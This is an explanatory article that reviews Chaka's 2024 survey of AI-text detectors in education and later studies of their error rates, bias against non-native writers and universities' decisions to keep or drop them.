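# Chaka's 2024 review of AI-text detectors and the evidence on their reliability in education

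## How AI-text detectors work and how they fared in 2023

*Reviewing the performance of AI detection tools* (Chaka, 2024) covers 17 journal articles from 2023 that tested whether software can tell AI-written text from human writing. Chaka, a professor at the University of South Africa, concluded that the tools gave inconsistent results and that none was reliable.

An AI-text detector is a program that judges from the text alone whether an AI model wrote it, and returns a verdict or a likelihood score. Schools and universities became interested in detectors soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and gave students a quick way to produce a passable essay. By 2024, two thirds of American teachers were using detectors regularly, according to a survey cited in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026).

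### Two ways to build a detector

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, usually a likely one. Some detectors exploit this directly. They pass the finished text through a language model of their own and record how probable each word was, given the words before it. The usual summary of those probabilities is perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text's word choices are to the model. For a text of N words (strictly tokens, which are words or pieces of words):

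perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word i, given the earlier words) )

A text has a perplexity of 10 if the model gave every word a one-in-ten chance. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Edward Tian, who built the detector GPTZero, explains that after the words "Hi there, I am an AI", the word "assistant" keeps perplexity low and "potato" raises it. Perplexity-based detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI authorship. The simplest ones average the words' log probabilities and apply a cut-off.

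Early versions of GPTZero added a measure that Tian called burstiness, on the theory that people vary their writing more than models do. Some writers use the term for the mix of long and short sentences, but according to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), GPTZero took the standard deviation of the individual sentences' perplexities. It computed those with GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, so even when the text came from ChatGPT, they measured how predictable each sentence was to an older and weaker model.

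*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) refined the idea by making many small rewordings of a passage and checking whether they are less probable than the original. Model-written text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less probable. Rewording human text does not regularly lower its probability in this way.

The other way is to train a classifier on many labelled examples of human and AI writing, from which it learns the differences. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes one such classifier. The company collected human-written texts, split each into a prompt and a response, and had a range of language models respond to the same prompts. It then trained a language model to tell the human and AI responses apart, and set the cut-off high so that the classifier would label a text "likely AI-written" only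 when its confidence was very high. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes a later detector whose developers search for human texts that it misclassifies, then retrain it on those texts and AI-written counterparts.

A trained classifier can detect much more than how predictable a text is. But it is hard to tell what it has detected, and it can be wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar kinds of text, as OpenAI itself warned.

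Neither design has much in common with a plagiarism checker, though some companies sell the two together. A plagiarism checker looks for passages that match an existing source and shows the source, so that teacher and student can compare them. ChatGPT composes new sequences of words, so matching finds little. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, recount an earlier experiment in which 40 of 50 ChatGPT essays had similarity scores of 20% or less. A detector has no source to show, so its output cannot be cross-checked, as Chambers and Kelley point out. Weber-Wulff and colleagues conclude that a student whom a university accuses on a score alone has no way to mount a defence. They grant that plagiarism checkers raise false alarms too, but in those cases someone can look at the evidence.

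### Error rates and the base rate

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written. Its false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag. To work out how likely a flag is to be right, a teacher also needs the base rate, which is the share of all submitted texts that are AI-written.

If 1,000 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, a detector with a false-negative rate of 20% catches 800 of them. The false-positive rate determines how many of the 9,000 human-written essays it wrongly flags.

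| False-positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 800 | 810 | about half |
| 1% | 800 | 90 | about one in ten |
| 0.01% | 800 | about 1 | about one in 800 |

Even with a false-positive rate of 9%, a flagged essay in this example is no more likely to be AI-written than human-written. The result also depends on how many essays are AI-written. If only 350 of the 10,000 were, and the detector still caught 80% of them, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 97 wrong flags and 280 right ones, so roughly a quarter of the accused students would be innocent. A base rate that low is plausible. Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism checker is common in universities, added an AI detector in April 2023. In its first weeks, the detector rated 3.5% of 38 million submissions as at least 80% AI-written, as Campus Technology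 reported in *Turnitin* (2023). That figure gives only a rough idea of the true rate, because it includes the detector's errors and leaves out essays with a smaller AI-written share.

### The first detectors after ChatGPT

Tian, then a 22-year-old student at Princeton, wrote GPTZero over the winter break and put it online on 2 January 2023. More than 30,000 people used it within a week, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Student Creates App to Detect Essays Written by AI*; Tian later put the number at half a million. Many companies then released detectors of their own. For *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023), Orenstrakh, Karnalim and colleagues searched for detectors that January and February and found that some were probably copies of a free classifier OpenAI published in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text. In April they ran eight detectors on coursework that computer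 science students had submitted between 2016 and 2018. GPTZero labelled 52 of 114 human-written submissions as AI-written.

OpenAI released a new classifier on 31 January 2023. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, the classifier would flag 260 AI-written essays and 810 honest ones in the example above, so about three in four flags would be wrong. That share may be too high, since ordinary essays may be easier to classify than a challenge set. OpenAI advised against using the tool as the main basis for a decision and called it very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters. The company withdrew it on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

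Quill.org and CommonLit, two education organisations, also took down their joint detector, AI Writing Check, as The Markup reported in *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023). Turnitin, by contrast, stood by its claim of a false-positive rate below 1% for documents in which the detector finds more than 20% AI writing, citing its own test on 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT was released.

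### Fourteen tools on 54 documents

The broadest independent test of that spring came from Weber-Wulff and colleagues, a group of academic-integrity researchers, most of them in Europe. They tried 14 tools between March and May 2023, 12 of them open to the public plus the commercial systems of Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck. Nine people each supplied six documents:

- a text of their own in English
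- a text of their own in another language, which they put through machine translation
- two texts straight from ChatGPT
- a ChatGPT text that they reworded by hand
- a ChatGPT text that they ran through the paraphrasing tool Quillbot

That made 54 documents and 756 tests. None of the human-written material had been online, so no model could have trained on it.

When the team counted uncertain verdicts that leaned the right way as mistakes, every tool scored below 80% accuracy. Turnitin did best with 76%, and Content at Scale did worst with 33%. When the team accepted those verdicts as correct, Turnitin reached 81% and Compilatio 80%. The team judged the tools "neither accurate nor reliable" and concluded that universities should not use them.

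Most of the failures behind the overall accuracy figure came from AI texts that someone had deliberately disguised, which made up a third of the documents. On average, the tools missed about 20% of the plain ChatGPT texts, 52% of the hand-edited ones and 71% of the paraphrased ones. Turnitin got 35 of the 36 undisguised documents right even on the strict count. Content at Scale did not label any document as AI-written, so it made no errors on human writing but was useless as a detector.

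False positives were rarer than the headline suggests. Eight of the 14 tools had none. GPTZero wrongly flagged 9 of the 18 human-written documents and was the only tool to flag any that were written directly in English. The other tools' false positives were all machine-translated texts, which is a concern for students who write in their own language and translate their work. But 18 documents are far too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A tool that wrongly flags one human text in ten would have about a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

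### Non-native writers

A Stanford study did the most to turn opinion against detectors. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors in March 2023 on two sets of human writing: 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese education forum, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The mean false-positive rate was 61.22% on the TOEFL essays and 5.19% on the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged as AI-generated by at least one detector, and 18 by all seven.

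Those 18 had markedly lower perplexity than the rest, which suggested why they were flagged. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler constructions, so their next word is easier to predict, and a detector that treats predictability as a sign of machine writing will mistake their work for a machine's. The Stanford team tested this by having ChatGPT rework the essays. When it enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the flag rate fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. The TOEFL result is the stronger evidence, because the detectors flagged fewer essays after an AI model had worked on them. The American essays had also been reworded by ChatGPT, so flagging them was no longer clearly an error.

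Liang and colleagues called the study a pilot. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. The two groups of writers also differed in ways other than native language, such as age and assigned task.

Turnitin was not among the seven tools in the Stanford study, and it responded later in 2023 with its own test. It objected that the TOEFL essays were all shorter than 150 words, whereas its detector accepted nothing under 300. It then drew several thousand essays by native and non-native writers from public collections. On texts of 300 words or more, the two groups' false-positive rates did not differ significantly, and both were slightly above the company's 1% target. On texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and the error rate was significantly above the target. Turnitin was testing its own product, and it used mostly school-level essays because it had no comparable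 set of full-length university work. Its results do not contradict the Stanford result, which concerned shorter essays and other detectors.

Later research suggests that false positives came from crude uses of word probability, and that their rate varies enormously between tools. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native writers between 2018 and 2022. Four methods that rely on simple word-probability statistics flagged practically all of them. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities that different language models assign to a text, flagged almost none. OpenAI's 2019 classifier for GPT-2 text flagged 93%. Yet when Chambers and Kelley ran that classifier on about 60,000 Reddit posts, it flagged 1.7% (and slightly more of the posts from autism forums than of the others). A false-positive rate therefore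 depends on both the detector and the kind of text, and a rate measured on one kind of writing may be a very poor guide to the rate on another.

The products have changed too. GPTZero, which raised many false alarms in the spring of 2023, replaced perplexity and burstiness with a deep-learning model that autumn, according to its page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* When the research institute Epoch AI tested a 2026 version of GPTZero on 495 passages of human writing, the detector flagged none of them.

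## What Chaka's review did and found

*Reviewing the performance of AI detection tools* combines other researchers' tests with one of Chaka's own. Chaka wanted to know which detectors performed best and whether universities could rely on them. He found no earlier peer-reviewed review of the question.

### From 7,515 search results to 17 articles

In October and November 2023, Chaka searched 14 platforms: Google, Bing, eleven academic databases and ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers. The searches returned 7,515 results. Of these, 5,800 were duplicates and 1,450 fell outside the period from January to November 2023. Chaka discarded 200 more based on their titles and abstracts, read the remaining 65 in full and rejected most of them as off topic. Chaka excluded seven more because each had tested only one detector. Sixteen articles remained, and Chaka found one more by searching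 their references and later papers that cited them.

Chaka's inclusion rules kept out a good deal of evidence. Only peer-reviewed journal articles qualified, at a time when most of the research existed as preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The 14-tool test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, which Chaka cites as a preprint, is therefore not among the 17 articles reviewed. The rules also excluded tests of a single detector, which makes sense for a ranking, but such tests can still measure an error rate. Neither rule explains the absence of the Stanford study of non-native writers, which covered seven detectors and appeared in a journal in 2023.

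Chaka and a second rater scored every article on a checklist of 16 yes-or-no questions about its quality. Their agreement, expressed as Cohen's kappa, was 0.82. Kappa allows for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, so 0.82 is high. But it only measures how consistently two people applied the checklist. The quality scores did not affect the detector ranking, which gave small and large tests equal weight.

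Eleven of the 17 articles were research papers. The others were two opinion papers, a commentary, a report, a brief communication and a viewpoint. Most of the 17 came from medicine and the natural sciences, followed by English language studies. Each article tested between two and sixteen tools, most often three, and all 17 used text from ChatGPT.

### The ranking, and two of the tests behind it

Chaka ranked the detectors by counting the articles in which each came top or joint top. Crossplag did so in three articles and Copyleaks in two. Content at Scale also did so in two, according to Chaka's own list, but the ranking does not mention it. Duplichecker and Writer did worst, with poor results in two articles each.

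The central finding of Chaka's review was that detectors performed inconsistently, which ten of the 17 articles reported among their main findings. OpenAI's classifier came top in one article and did badly in three others. Crossplag, Content at Scale, Sapling and GPTZero also did well in one article and badly in another. Five articles also concluded that most detectors worked only, or mainly, in English.

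The largest comparison among the 17 was William H. Walters's *The Effectiveness of Software Designed to Detect AI-Generated Writing* (2023), which ran 16 detectors on 126 short papers. ChatGPT wrote 84 of them, half with GPT-3.5 and half with its stronger successor, GPT-4. First-year students at an American college had written the other 42 in 2014 and 2015. Copyleaks, Turnitin and Originality.ai were highly accurate on all three sets. Most of the other detectors could tell GPT-3.5 papers from student papers but had trouble with GPT-4 papers, according to De La Salle University's *fact sheet ai detector tools* and Gillham's *Originality.ai Ranked Among Top-Tier AI Text Detectors According to the Study*.

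Gillham founded Originality.ai and has an interest in the result, but the top three detectors are the same in Chaka's own account of the study. According to Gillham's figures, Originality.ai caught all 84 AI-written papers. It cleared 95% of the student papers and returned "uncertain" on the rest, so it wrongly flagged none. That is a good result, but 42 student papers are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate.

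Sapling and Content at Scale were at the bottom of Walters's ranking, but they shared first place in another of the 17 articles, which tested only ChatGPT text.

A smaller test shows how much depends on what one counts. Elkhatat, Elsaid and Almeer (2023), in *Evaluating the efficacy of AI content detection tools*, had ChatGPT write 30 paragraphs of around 100 words on cooling towers, 15 with each model. They added five human-written paragraphs from chemical engineering students' lab reports of 2018 and ran everything through five detectors. They converted the detectors' outputs to a common scale, on which an AI score above 60% counted as a flag and one below 40% as a clearance. Adding up their text-by-text results gives this:

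| Detector | GPT-3.5 texts caught (of 15) | GPT-4 texts caught (of 15) | Human texts cleared (of 5) | Right in total (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 15 | 14 | 4 | 33 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 15 | 13 | 0 | 28 |
| Crossplag | 15 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| GPTZero | 14 | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| Writer | 12 | 1 | 2 | 15 |

OpenAI's classifier detected nearly all the AI text but also flagged every student's writing. Crossplag produced no false positives but missed most of the GPT-4 paragraphs. Chaka credits Crossplag with a marginal advantage in accuracy in this test, one of the three wins that put it first. But Copyleaks won easily on the total, and if it were given this win instead, it would lead the overall ranking by three wins to two.

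### How far the conclusion follows

That reversal points to the main weakness of the method. Chaka did not pool the articles' error rates, so the ranking does not reflect the size of each test or the margin of each win. Crossplag shared another of its three wins with Originality.ai in an article by Odri and Yoon that tested eleven detectors. According to Chaka's later description, that experiment used one text by GPT-4, six altered versions of it and one human passage from 1960. A joint win on those eight texts counts as much in the ranking as a joint win on Walters's 126 papers. Chaka also states that Crossplag came top in all three articles that had tested it, which cannot be right, because Walters tested it too and Chaka lists a further article in which it did badly.

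Nor can a reader learn from the review how often detectors accuse honest students. Five of the 17 articles, by Chaka's count, used only AI-written text. Such a test yields no false-positive rate, and a program that labelled everything as AI-written would get full marks. (One of the five is the study by Elkhatat and colleagues, which did include human paragraphs, as Chaka mentions elsewhere in the review.)

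Chaka calls a detector reliable only if it identifies AI-written and human-written text without any error "across all contexts of writing". No tool in the 17 articles met that standard, and no test could show that a tool did, because a test covers a limited number of texts and contexts. Plagiarism checkers and human markers would also fail this standard. Under this definition, Originality.ai, which made no outright errors in Walters's test, counts as unreliable, just like a detector that is wrong half the time. A university needs to know how often a tool errs on the kind of writing its students submit, and whether that is rare enough for the intended use.

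Chaka goes further and agrees with the claim that reliable detection is becoming mathematically impossible, citing a LinkedIn post. Researchers have made a formal argument for a limit on detection, but Chaka does not cite it, and tests of existing products could not prove the claim.

Two other flaws matter less. The review gives 23 as the number of articles left after excluding 41 of the 65 full texts, when it should be 24. One article would hardly change the findings. The review also includes one of Chaka's own articles, which supplied one of Copyleaks's two wins. Reviewers often have to include their own work, and Copyleaks also did well in other people's tests.

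The review's finding that detectors were inconsistent holds up. It does not depend on the strict definition of reliability or on the win count, because the individual studies show it directly. The same products came top in one test and bottom in another, and several that handled GPT-3.5 well failed on GPT-4. A university in 2023 had good reason not to trust a detector based on one favourable test, let alone the vendor's advertised accuracy. The broader claim that no detector was reliable is true only in the sense that none was perfect.

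### The recommendation

Despite the verdict, Chaka recommends using AI detectors together with traditional plagiarism checkers and human reviewers. Elkhatat and colleagues likewise advised universities to add manual review and never to decide a misconduct case on a detector's output alone.

The review does not explain how to combine the detectors' verdicts, though the method strongly affects the error rates. Suppose two detectors each have a false-positive rate of 5% and make their mistakes independently. If a flag from either is enough to start an inquiry, almost 10% of honest students will face one. If both must flag the work, the figure falls to 0.25%, but the detectors will miss more AI-written work.

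In practice, detectors' mistakes are correlated. Four of the five detectors in the cooling-tower study flagged the same paragraph by a student, and Copyleaks rated it 99.9% AI. The seven detectors in the Stanford study also shared some of their false positives. Adding more detectors therefore protects students less than it would if the mistakes were independent, and a writing style that misleads one detector may well mislead another.

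One of the 17 articles confirmed that plagiarism checkers help little in detecting AI text. Chaka reports this finding but still includes plagiarism checkers in the recommendation.

### Chaka's own tests

The review included one of Chaka's own articles, published in July 2023. Chaka (2023), in *Detecting AI content in responses generated by ChatGPT, YouChat, and Chatsonic*, asked three chatbots questions about applied English language studies, such as "What is translanguaging?", and ran their 21 answers through the free versions of five detectors. Copyleaks identified 15 of the answers as AI-written, OpenAI's classifier 9, GPTZero 8 and Writer 7. GLTR, an older tool that colours words by how predictable they are, correctly indicated AI writing in only one. The test included no human writing, so it measured only how much AI text the detectors missed.

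Chaka also used Google Translate to translate the six ChatGPT answers into German, French, Spanish, Southern Sotho and isiZulu. GPTZero classified all 30 translations as human-written. Copyleaks, which did not support the two African languages, identified 14 of the 18 translations into the other three as AI-generated. GPTZero had given the English answers perplexities between 38 and 90, but it gave one German translation 2,478. This suggests that it failed because it relied at that time on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A model trained mostly on English will give almost any German text a high perplexity, whoever wrote it.

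The paper sets out the standard that Chaka later applied in the review. Chaka writes that universities are waiting for a detector that classifies every text correctly and "are not interested in percentage and probabilistic estimates".

In a larger test, reported in *Accuracy pecking order*, Chaka (2024) instead used only human writing. The test used 40 essays, averaging about 440 words, that students at a South African distance-learning university had submitted between 2018 and 2022. Half came from students who gave English as their home language and half from students who gave another. Chaka ran the essays through 30 free detectors in January and February 2024.

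Only Copyleaks and Undetectable AI correctly identified all 40 essays as human-written. Nine detectors got every essay wrong, and the other 19 got some wrong. Duplichecker tied for fourth, although it was one of the two worst tools in the review. Chaka concluded that most available detectors, especially free ones, were unfit for purpose. But because the test included no AI-written text, the ranking favors detectors that rarely flag text, and one that never flagged anything would have tied for first.

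The false-positive counts also need a closer look because Chaka appears to have counted any AI score above zero as a false positive. In one set of ten essays, Writer rated eight as 100% human, and Chaka recorded the other two as false positives although their AI scores averaged 2.5%. In another set, ZeroGPT's single "false positive" was an essay with a score of 6.88%. Chaka defends the strict view by arguing that any AI percentage, "however negligible it may be", damages an honest student's reputation. A teacher might grow suspicious of a 7% score, but few would accuse a student because of it, and some products do not show scores that low. A Turnitin vice-president says in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that the company does not report scores below 20%. Elkhatat and colleagues would have counted these Writer and ZeroGPT results as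 correct.

The rule changes the results a great deal. Under it Writer has 14 false positives in 40 essays and ZeroGPT has nine. The paper gives the total AI score for each set of ten essays, which limits how many of them can have scored high:

| Lowest AI score that counts as a flag | Writer, essays wrongly flagged (of 40) | ZeroGPT, essays wrongly flagged (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Anything above 0% | 14 | 9 |
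| 20% | at most 5 | at most 4 |
| 50% | at most 2 | at most 1 |

Chaka printed individual scores only for Writer and ZeroGPT, as examples, so it is impossible to tell whether the nine detectors at the bottom would also look better. Those nine may really have labelled every essay as AI-written. But one of them, GLTR, gives no verdict, only coloured words that Chaka had to interpret. Another is a demonstration version of OpenAI's 2019 classifier, which flagged very few of the Reddit posts in Chambers and Kelley's test. It returns a probability, which is hardly ever exactly zero.

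*Accuracy pecking order* found no bias by first language. The detector Writer gave an AI score to six of the 20 essays by native speakers and eight of the 20 by non-native speakers. For ZeroGPT, the figures were seven and two. Chaka notes that this does not refute the Stanford study, which used different essays. The South African essays were about three times as long as the TOEFL ones, and their authors were taking university modules in English. Eleven of the 30 detectors treated all 40 essays alike, so they could not have shown a difference between the groups. For the other 19, a gap as wide as the Stanford one, 61% against 5%, would have been hard to miss even with only 20 essays in each group, but chance variation could easily have hidden a gap of ten or twenty percentage points.

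## Tests of newer detectors, 2024 to 2026

Chaka tested free detectors in early 2024. The tests that changed the evidence on reliability began in 2025 and focused on a few commercial products, especially Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai.

### Fixing the false-positive rate first

Raising a detector's cut-off reduces false positives but makes it miss more AI text, so one detector may have fewer false positives than another simply because its maker chose a higher cut-off. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) of the University of Chicago remove this difference by holding every detector to the same "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate that an institution would tolerate. They adjust each detector's cut-off until it meets the cap on a sample of human writing, then compare how much AI text the detectors miss. Under a cap of 0.5%, a detector may flag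 at most five of 1,000 human texts, and a weak detector can meet that limit only by flagging almost nothing.

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: novel excerpts, news articles, blog posts, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each generated a counterpart to every passage. Pangram was the only detector that could meet a 0.5% cap on false positives without missing much more AI text. Originality.ai came second, and an open-source classifier trained on GPT-2 output became useless under strict caps.

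In a separate comparison, the researchers gave each detector the cut-off that best separated the human and AI texts. Pangram then wrongly flagged none of the 1,000 novel excerpts and less than 1% of the short reviews, and it missed at most 2% of the AI text in any category. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of the medium and long passages but up to 2.4% of the product reviews, which averaged about 80 words. The open-source classifier wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human texts, depending on the genre.

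These figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same texts they then scored, and chose them separately for each genre. Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's best cut-off at 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A university has to pick a cut-off before it knows which texts are AI-written. This is less of a problem for Pangram than it seems, because its results on medium and long passages held up at fixed cut-offs too. But the sample contained no student essays, and half of it came from novels published before 2000.

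### Mixed texts and imitation

A test published in February 2026 in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* gave a much worse result. Turnitin and Originality.ai were tested on 192 texts, including essays by learners of English, professional writing, AI text, and mixtures of human and AI writing. Turnitin classified 61% of them correctly and Originality.ai 69%, according to the careers site Academic Jobs. Both did badly on the mixtures, and Originality.ai recognised almost none. Overall accuracy in such a test depends heavily on how many mixtures it includes.

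*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026), by a researcher at the testing organisation ETS, concludes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify text that mixes human and AI writing. Hao is more hopeful about standardised exams because, unlike in ordinary coursework, the examiner knows the questions in advance, has many authentic answers, and can generate a couple of hundred AI essays per question to check for overlap.

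In June 2026, Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The human writing was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. If the 495 texts were independent, a detector that flagged none could still have a true rate of wrongly flagging human writing as high as about 0.6% (3/495, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so the texts were not fully independent and the real limit is higher.

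Three leading models of the time also wrote 297 passages from a plain prompt and another 297 in the style of a particular author. No detector missed more than two of the plain passages. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to detect, and each detector missed about a quarter of them or more. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss, although a teacher who saw one might well investigate further. Counting "Mixed" as a catch lowers Pangram's miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

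### AI-edited text

Many students draft an essay themselves and then ask a model to improve the English. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, examined what detectors make of such text. They took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reworded each abstract, and also wrote a new one from the article itself. The table gives the share that each detector flagged:

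| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published abstract, unchanged | 0% | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| Published abstract, reworded by Gemini | 64% | 38% | 80% | 49% |
| New abstract, written by Gemini | 97% | 84% | 97% | 85% |

The 15% and 9% in the top row are not false-positive rates because, as Karr and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows which of the recent authors had used AI. The older abstracts suggest that many had. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts and 2% of the recent chemistry ones, but none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–2015. This suggests that the gap does not come from a general bias against the humanities. Either theologians started using AI or their prose changed substantially in ten years. Karr and colleagues also found higher scores for texts with more long words and academic vocabulary,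 but that analysis pooled the originals with the AI versions, so it cannot show what would trigger a flag on purely human writing.

The middle row shows the serious problem for universities, though whether its flags are errors depends on the course rules. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts that Gemini had reworded. Those flags are correct if a course forbids AI rewording and false positives if it allows it, and the paper counts them both ways. The paper also calls the rewording light and treats it as a stand-in for permitted help. That is generous, because the prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and did not limit it to grammar. A student who has a model fix only commas and verb endings may run a much lower risk of being flagged.

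Karr and colleagues then put the texts through software that rewrites AI output to avoid detection, and the two detectors flagged at most about 4% of the AI versions. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different rewriting tool a year earlier, so results for one tool do not carry over to another. Still, a student who sets out to deceive may be less likely to be flagged than one who openly uses AI to polish a draft.

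Human editing also changes the scores that at least some freely available detectors give. Park and colleagues compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers before and after a native speaker edited them. In 7 of the 13 detectors, the average score shifted by at least a fifth of a standard deviation, a conventional minimum for a difference that matters in practice. The shifts went in opposite directions. MAGE, a trained classifier, flagged 19% of the manuscripts before editing and 9% after, while LastDE+, which uses word probabilities, flagged 20% before and 26% after. Scores generally shifted more when the editing was heavier.

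This is good evidence that such detectors respond to polish as well as to origin, since the author and content stayed the same. The count of seven overstates the practical effect, because three of them flagged practically every manuscript both before and after editing. Binoculars flagged about 0.1% both times. The study covered no commercial detector, and one of its authors works at Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

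A review published in *Discover Education* in October 2026 covered 90 studies from 2020 to 2026. It reported false positives, problems with language differences and large disagreements between detectors, according to MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026), an article that links to a detector company's site. These results agree with Chaka's main finding and draw on many more studies. But much of the research from those years concerns detectors that their makers have since withdrawn or rebuilt, so the review is a weak guide to the best current ones.

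### General-purpose models as detectors

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest of these tests to include a commercial detector. The test pooled 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and academic writing. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts, which puts the upper limit for its false-positive rate on such texts at about 0.03%. It caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts.

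Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model not trained specifically for detection, also caught 97% and flagged one of the 9,687. The researchers gave it the text and asked who had written it. As recently as March, Hao had called this approach highly unreliable, which was true of older models. On a smaller sample, accuracy at identifying the writer rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

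Two of the twelve authors work for companies with an interest in the result, Pangram Labs and Google DeepMind. The team excluded texts whose human authorship it doubted, such as old web pages with AI summaries attached. This is sensible in a test, but nobody sorts coursework this way before running it through a detector. Because the datasets are public, the detectors may have been trained on some of the texts. The team checked this with 200 stories newer than the training data, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4%.

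Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on human text that a model had edited, because the datasets and the company classify such text differently. The datasets count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only if the changes pass a certain threshold, so it may count a lightly edited text as human writing.

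### Why the results differ

Much of the difference in results comes from the choice of product. Pangram has the strongest results. The tests by Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, Karr and colleagues, and Desai and colleagues did not include Turnitin, which many universities had. Turnitin's 61% in the February test combines false positives with missed AI text, so it does not show how often Turnitin wrongly flags honest students' work. Results also depend on the version. Three of the 2026 tests used three different versions of Pangram, and University of Kentucky guidance warns that a detector's performance can change within a semester.

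Detectors made more errors on very short passages in the Chicago test, as expected with less text to analyze, but did worse on longer texts in the February test. Long documents may be more likely to mix human and AI passages, though the published summaries do not show whether this caused the worse results.

The lowest false-positive rates all come from texts whose human authorship was practically certain, usually because they predate ChatGPT. Only such texts allow a test without doubts about authorship, but they become less representative of student writing every year, because students now read a great deal of AI prose and may write more like it. Testers often have no independent way of knowing who wrote more recent work. For example, when Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram had labelled human, Desai and colleagues could not tell which was right.

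### What universities did

Many universities stopped using AI detectors even as the best ones improved. The University of Waterloo in Canada switched off Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025. Its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites the 14-tool test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues as one of the reasons.

Washington State University cancelled its contract for the Turnitin detector in February 2026. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo from the provost's office, reports that Turnitin analysed 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024 and estimates that it wrongly flagged almost 1,485. Davis calculated this estimate by applying a 1% false-positive rate, the lower end of the range that the memo attributes to Turnitin, to every assessment, including any that were AI-written. The memo does not give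 the total number of flags, so readers cannot work out from it what share were wrong.

Davis also reports that 33% of the hearing board's AI cases between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had offered only a detector result. Those students went through hearings on evidence the university considered insufficient, though they were not necessarily innocent. Some teachers objected to the cancellation. The faculty forum post *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* complains that it came mid-semester without warning, and that online and writing-heavy courses face substantial unauthorised AI use. By October, other US universities were also abandoning detectors, according to AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026).

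In South Africa, the University of Cape Town stopped using Turnitin's AI score on 1 October 2025. In *Introducing UCT’s AI in Education Framework*, the deputy vice-chancellor, Collier-Reed, attributed the decision to the risk to student trust and fairness. Stellenbosch followed at the end of that year, and the University of the Free State on 1 July 2026. In the Free State announcement, du Toit (2026) promised more oral, practical and reflective assessment.

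Other South African universities kept their detectors, according to a survey of nine institutions in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026). North-West University defends its detector as a useful first indicator, citing accuracy above 98% and a false-positive rate below 1%. The University of South Africa, where Chaka works, requires academics to review a detector's output before they refer a case to a college integrity committee. The committee validates the report before it recommends the case to the disciplinary office. This process resembles what Chaka's review recommended.

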